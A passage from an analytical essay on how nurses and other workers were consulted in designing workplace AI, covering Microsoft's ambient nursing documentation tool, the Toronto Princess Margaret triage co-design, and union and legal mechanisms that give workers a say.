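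Frontline nurses did take part in testing. *Mercy Advances Groundbreaking AI Tool for Nursing* (Taylor, 2025), published by the Missouri-based health system itself, reports that nurses on Mercy's medical and surgical wards narrated their care in real time so that Microsoft could improve the tool. *How Stanford, Tampa General are using ambient AI for nurses*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 24 Stanford nurses tried a version that their chief nursing information officer described as "not a fully formed product". Both groups therefore used the tool while developers could still change it, earlier in development than most of the British social workers encountered theirs.

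Microsoft had already been selling software that listens to doctors' consultations for several years, and its article on the nursing workflow presents the nursing tool as building on that success. Yet in *Built with nurses, shaped by trust*, from May 2026, Microsoft claims to have worked alongside nurses "instead of starting with a predefined solution". Nurses may well have shaped how the software handles flowsheets, but Microsoft already had a listening product when they became involved, and it seems unlikely that the project would have recommended abolishing many of the forms.

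### What changed, for the tool and for the nurses

Mercy claims in its article that nurses' input "guided every step of development". Some features do look like the result of watching nurses work. Nurses can record at the bedside or dictate afterwards, which suits those who cannot say everything in front of a patient. The Austrian care workers' system ended up with a similar option. In March 2026 Microsoft announced that the tool covered complete sets of flowsheets, including those for admission, discharge and blood transfusions. The company criticised rival products for automating whatever is easiest and leaving nurses to fill the gaps.

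None of these accounts, however, links a specific request from nurses to a specific change, or mentions a request Microsoft refused. Tan and colleagues' far smaller study in Southeast Asia lets readers compare what practitioners raised with what the prototype offered. Without a similar comparison from Microsoft, outsiders can't tell whether the nurses made design decisions or mainly supplied test data.

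The nurses had to adapt as well. Periop Leader (2025) reports that Mercy spent about a year preparing to use the tool, partly by helping nurses speak in a way it could process. A nurse who said "pulses are palpable" had to learn to specify which pulses, because the software could not detect whether she was feeling a wrist or a foot. Mercy's chief nurse executive acknowledged that narrating each task does not always fit with the personal contact that draws people to nursing.

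Microsoft calls this way of working "care out loud". Mary Varghese Presti, a Microsoft vice president who used to be a paediatric nurse, told Fierce Healthcare that it involves patients more, because they hear what the nurse is checking. Speaking aloud could also put some invisible work on the record. But it is an extra task, and a frightened patient may not want to hear the nurse describe his condition aloud.

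The tool gives nurses control over each entry, but according to Novick, hospital administrators choose which forms and rows it fills in and get data on how widely staff have adopted it. Hospitals need this data to find out where training is lacking. They could also use it to pressure reluctant nurses to use the tool, much as monthly meetings about overrides put pressure on the Allegheny screeners.

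Microsoft's May 2026 article also announces links to wearable devices and "smart rooms" that capture information passively. A nurse can pause a recording on her own phone, but the article does not explain whether she could pause information capture in a smart room.

### What the nursing figures show

Mercy has published results for its nurses, using figures that Microsoft supplied:

| Measure | Reported change |
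|---|---|
| **Time saved by nurses who used the tool a lot** | 8–24 minutes per shift |
| **Incremental overtime** | 29% lower |
| **Delay in documentation** | 21% lower |
| **Patient satisfaction** | 4.5% higher |

The fall in overtime is the most relevant result for well-being, since nurses who finish on time get more rest. But Mercy does not report how many nurses the figures cover, or compare the figures with those for nurses who did not have the tool. Wards that were already improving might have cut overtime without it.

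The time saving is modest. Mercy's article puts documentation and administration at more than a quarter of a nurse's shift, which would be at least three hours of a 12-hour shift. Saving 8 to 24 minutes would reduce that by 13% at most. The figure also leaves out nurses who used the tool less. If 30 nurses out of 100 saved 16 minutes each and the others saved nothing, the average saving would be under five minutes. (These last numbers are invented.)

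There is little independent evidence on the nursing tool. Providence (2026), a health system that uses Dragon Copilot, found a modest reduction in documentation burden, but its study covered notes of conversations between patients and providers, not nurses' flowsheets. The randomised trials of similar software that measured burnout involved doctors and other practitioners.

A trial that began in May 2026 should provide more evidence about nurses. The University of Wisconsin, Madison plans to enrol 250 participants in *Ambient AI for Reducing Nursing Staff Documentation Time* and introduce the software in stages, as Afshar's team did. The trial will measure staff well-being and time spent on flowsheets. Its public summary does not name the product.

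Even if an AI tool clearly saved time, hospitals could use that time in different ways. HealthExec's *Ambient AI can win big for nursing* describes a case study of ambient AI that projected savings of 36.3 minutes per 12-hour shift if a whole health system adopted it. The researchers considered this large enough to be "economically actionable". For 20 nurses, the saving adds up to 726 minutes, about one nurse's shift. A hospital could use it to give all 20 a proper break, or to roster 19 instead. Rostering 19 would be harder in practice, because the time comes in scattered minutes and patients still need someone nearby. Still, Shuler was worried about this outcome, and nurses who help improve the software have no say in it unless their hospital gives them one.

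### A Toronto hospital that discussed the trade-offs

Princess Margaret, a publicly funded cancer hospital in Toronto, involved its nurses in planning an AI system and the jobs around it. Ferguson and Ratto, researchers at the University of Toronto who worked with the hospital's design team, describe the project. Triage nurses answer patients' calls and messages and decide who needs urgent care. They were short-staffed and stressed, and doubted that another system would help.

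The hospital's leaders had already set three goals. They wanted to cope with more patients on a limited budget, explore AI, and move the triage nurses out of the busy clinics to a separate site.

The team spent two months observing nurces across shifts and types of cancer. It recorded calls and handovers, the emotional work of dealing with patients in crisis, and the informal support that nurses gave one another. It then drew pairs of contrasting storyboards of a working day. In one pair, AI either transcribed voicemails and drafted notes in the background or handled the first contact with patients while nurses supervised the difficult cases. In another, nurses either used their own discretion or had software filter out non-triage tasks.

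Storyboards like these make job control easier to discuss than a list of features does. Strict filtering might protect a nurse from being given everyone else's work, but it could also stop her from helping a patient whose problem didn't fit the categories. Nurses and a working group discussed these consequences in co-design sessions. In the resulting prototype, nurses could accept, change or ignore the AI's suggestions, and the plans for the new site included areas where colleagues could support each other.

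The nurses had a say in the tool, the rules for using it and the office layout, but they did not get to decide whether to move. The design team had to take the union into account, but Ferguson and Ratto do not say it had a vote. They report more productive discussions and shorter conflicts, but no measurements of nurses' workload or health after the change.

### Is consultation just for show?

Shorter conflicts could mean that the nurses had solved real problems, or that management had found a smoother way to get what it wanted. Critics of participation suspect the latter. They think employers and vendors consult workers to win acceptance for a tool after its purpose, staffing levels and the use of any savings have been decided. One hospital executive quoted in Microsoft's article on the nursing workflow said, "We need to bring nurses along with the decision". She probably meant well, and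 she also wanted nurses to be part of the solution, but the remark sounds as though someone else makes the decision.

Nurses have reason to be suspicious of new technology at work. In Microsoft's *The future of AI isn't just in the office*, one of the company's designers concedes that electronic medical records mainly benefited administrators, insurers and technology vendors, and left nurses with more complexity and less time face to face with patients. The article proposes co-design, which it expects to align business goals with workers' needs. Co-design works when both sides share a goal, such as reducing clicks, but it does not help much when the hospital wants to employ fewer nurses.

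The best reply to the critics is that limited participation can still improve a tool. Nurses have to document their work whoever chose the software, and they are better off if the software fits their forms and lets them reject its mistakes. The Toronto nurses would be moving to another site anyway, so space there to talk to colleagues was worth having. If they had refused to take part on principle, they would have lost these improvements and might still not have stopped the move.

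This reply works for problems within the tool, but not when improving the tool makes a harmful plan easier to carry out. Nurses might, for instance, train software that their hospital then uses to justify higher patient numbers. Workers therefore need to know what their employer intends before they can judge whether helping is in their interest.

### Giving workers' views more force

Involving workers early is one remedy. Somers, in *The secret to successful AI implementations*, summarises an MIT paper that draws on more than 50 interviews with managers, academics, AI experts and union leaders. The paper recommends involving workers in defining the problem, designing the technology, planning training, and arranging a fair transition for those whose jobs change. Microsoft's nurses mainly took part in the design. If hospitals had asked them to define the problem, some might have named understaffing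 before documentation.

Workers also need paid time to take part in design. A director of nursing informatics can attend a design meeting as part of her job, but a nurse with six patients needs somebody to cover for her. If nobody pays for that cover, most of the people at the meeting will be office staff. The researchers who ran the home-sensor workshops paid participants, but accounts of Microsoft's work with nurses do not mention how the hospitals arranged the nurses' time.

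Legal rights matter most when the two sides disagree. In the United States, these rights come largely from union contracts. The Economic Policy Institute's November 2026 brief, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, argues that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protections against losing jobs to AI. It calls for Congress to strengthen bargaining through laws such as the PRO Act. The AFL-CIO's technology institute co-produced the series that includes the brief, so strong support for unions is to be expected, but the Las Vegas agreements support the brief's main point.

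German law gives elected works councils a say that does not depend entirely on bargaining strength. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors staff behaviour or performance, and if they cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. This would cover software that tracks how often a nurse uses it. The law gives staff much less power over how many nurses the hospital employs.

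Companies could also publish their reasons for refusing workers' requests. After each summit, Microsoft could list the proposals it had heard, what it did about each one and why. It would not have to accept any of them, and it could leave out commercial secrets. If the list was full of slide-conversion features and Microsoft had marked every request about workload "outside our control", unions would know that they needed to negotiate with employers instead.

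Some survey evidence links consultation with better jobs. In 2022 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in finance and manufacturing across seven countries. About four in five of the workers who used AI said it had improved their performance, and about three in five said they enjoyed their work more. Workers tended to report better results where employers consulted staff or their representatives about new technology.

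The survey cannot establish that consultation caused the difference, because considerate employers may both consult their staff and treat them well in other ways. It also took place before ChatGPT was released and did not cover hospitals or social care. Workers were asked only whether their employer consulted anyone, so they could truthfully answer yes even if the consultation changed nothing.
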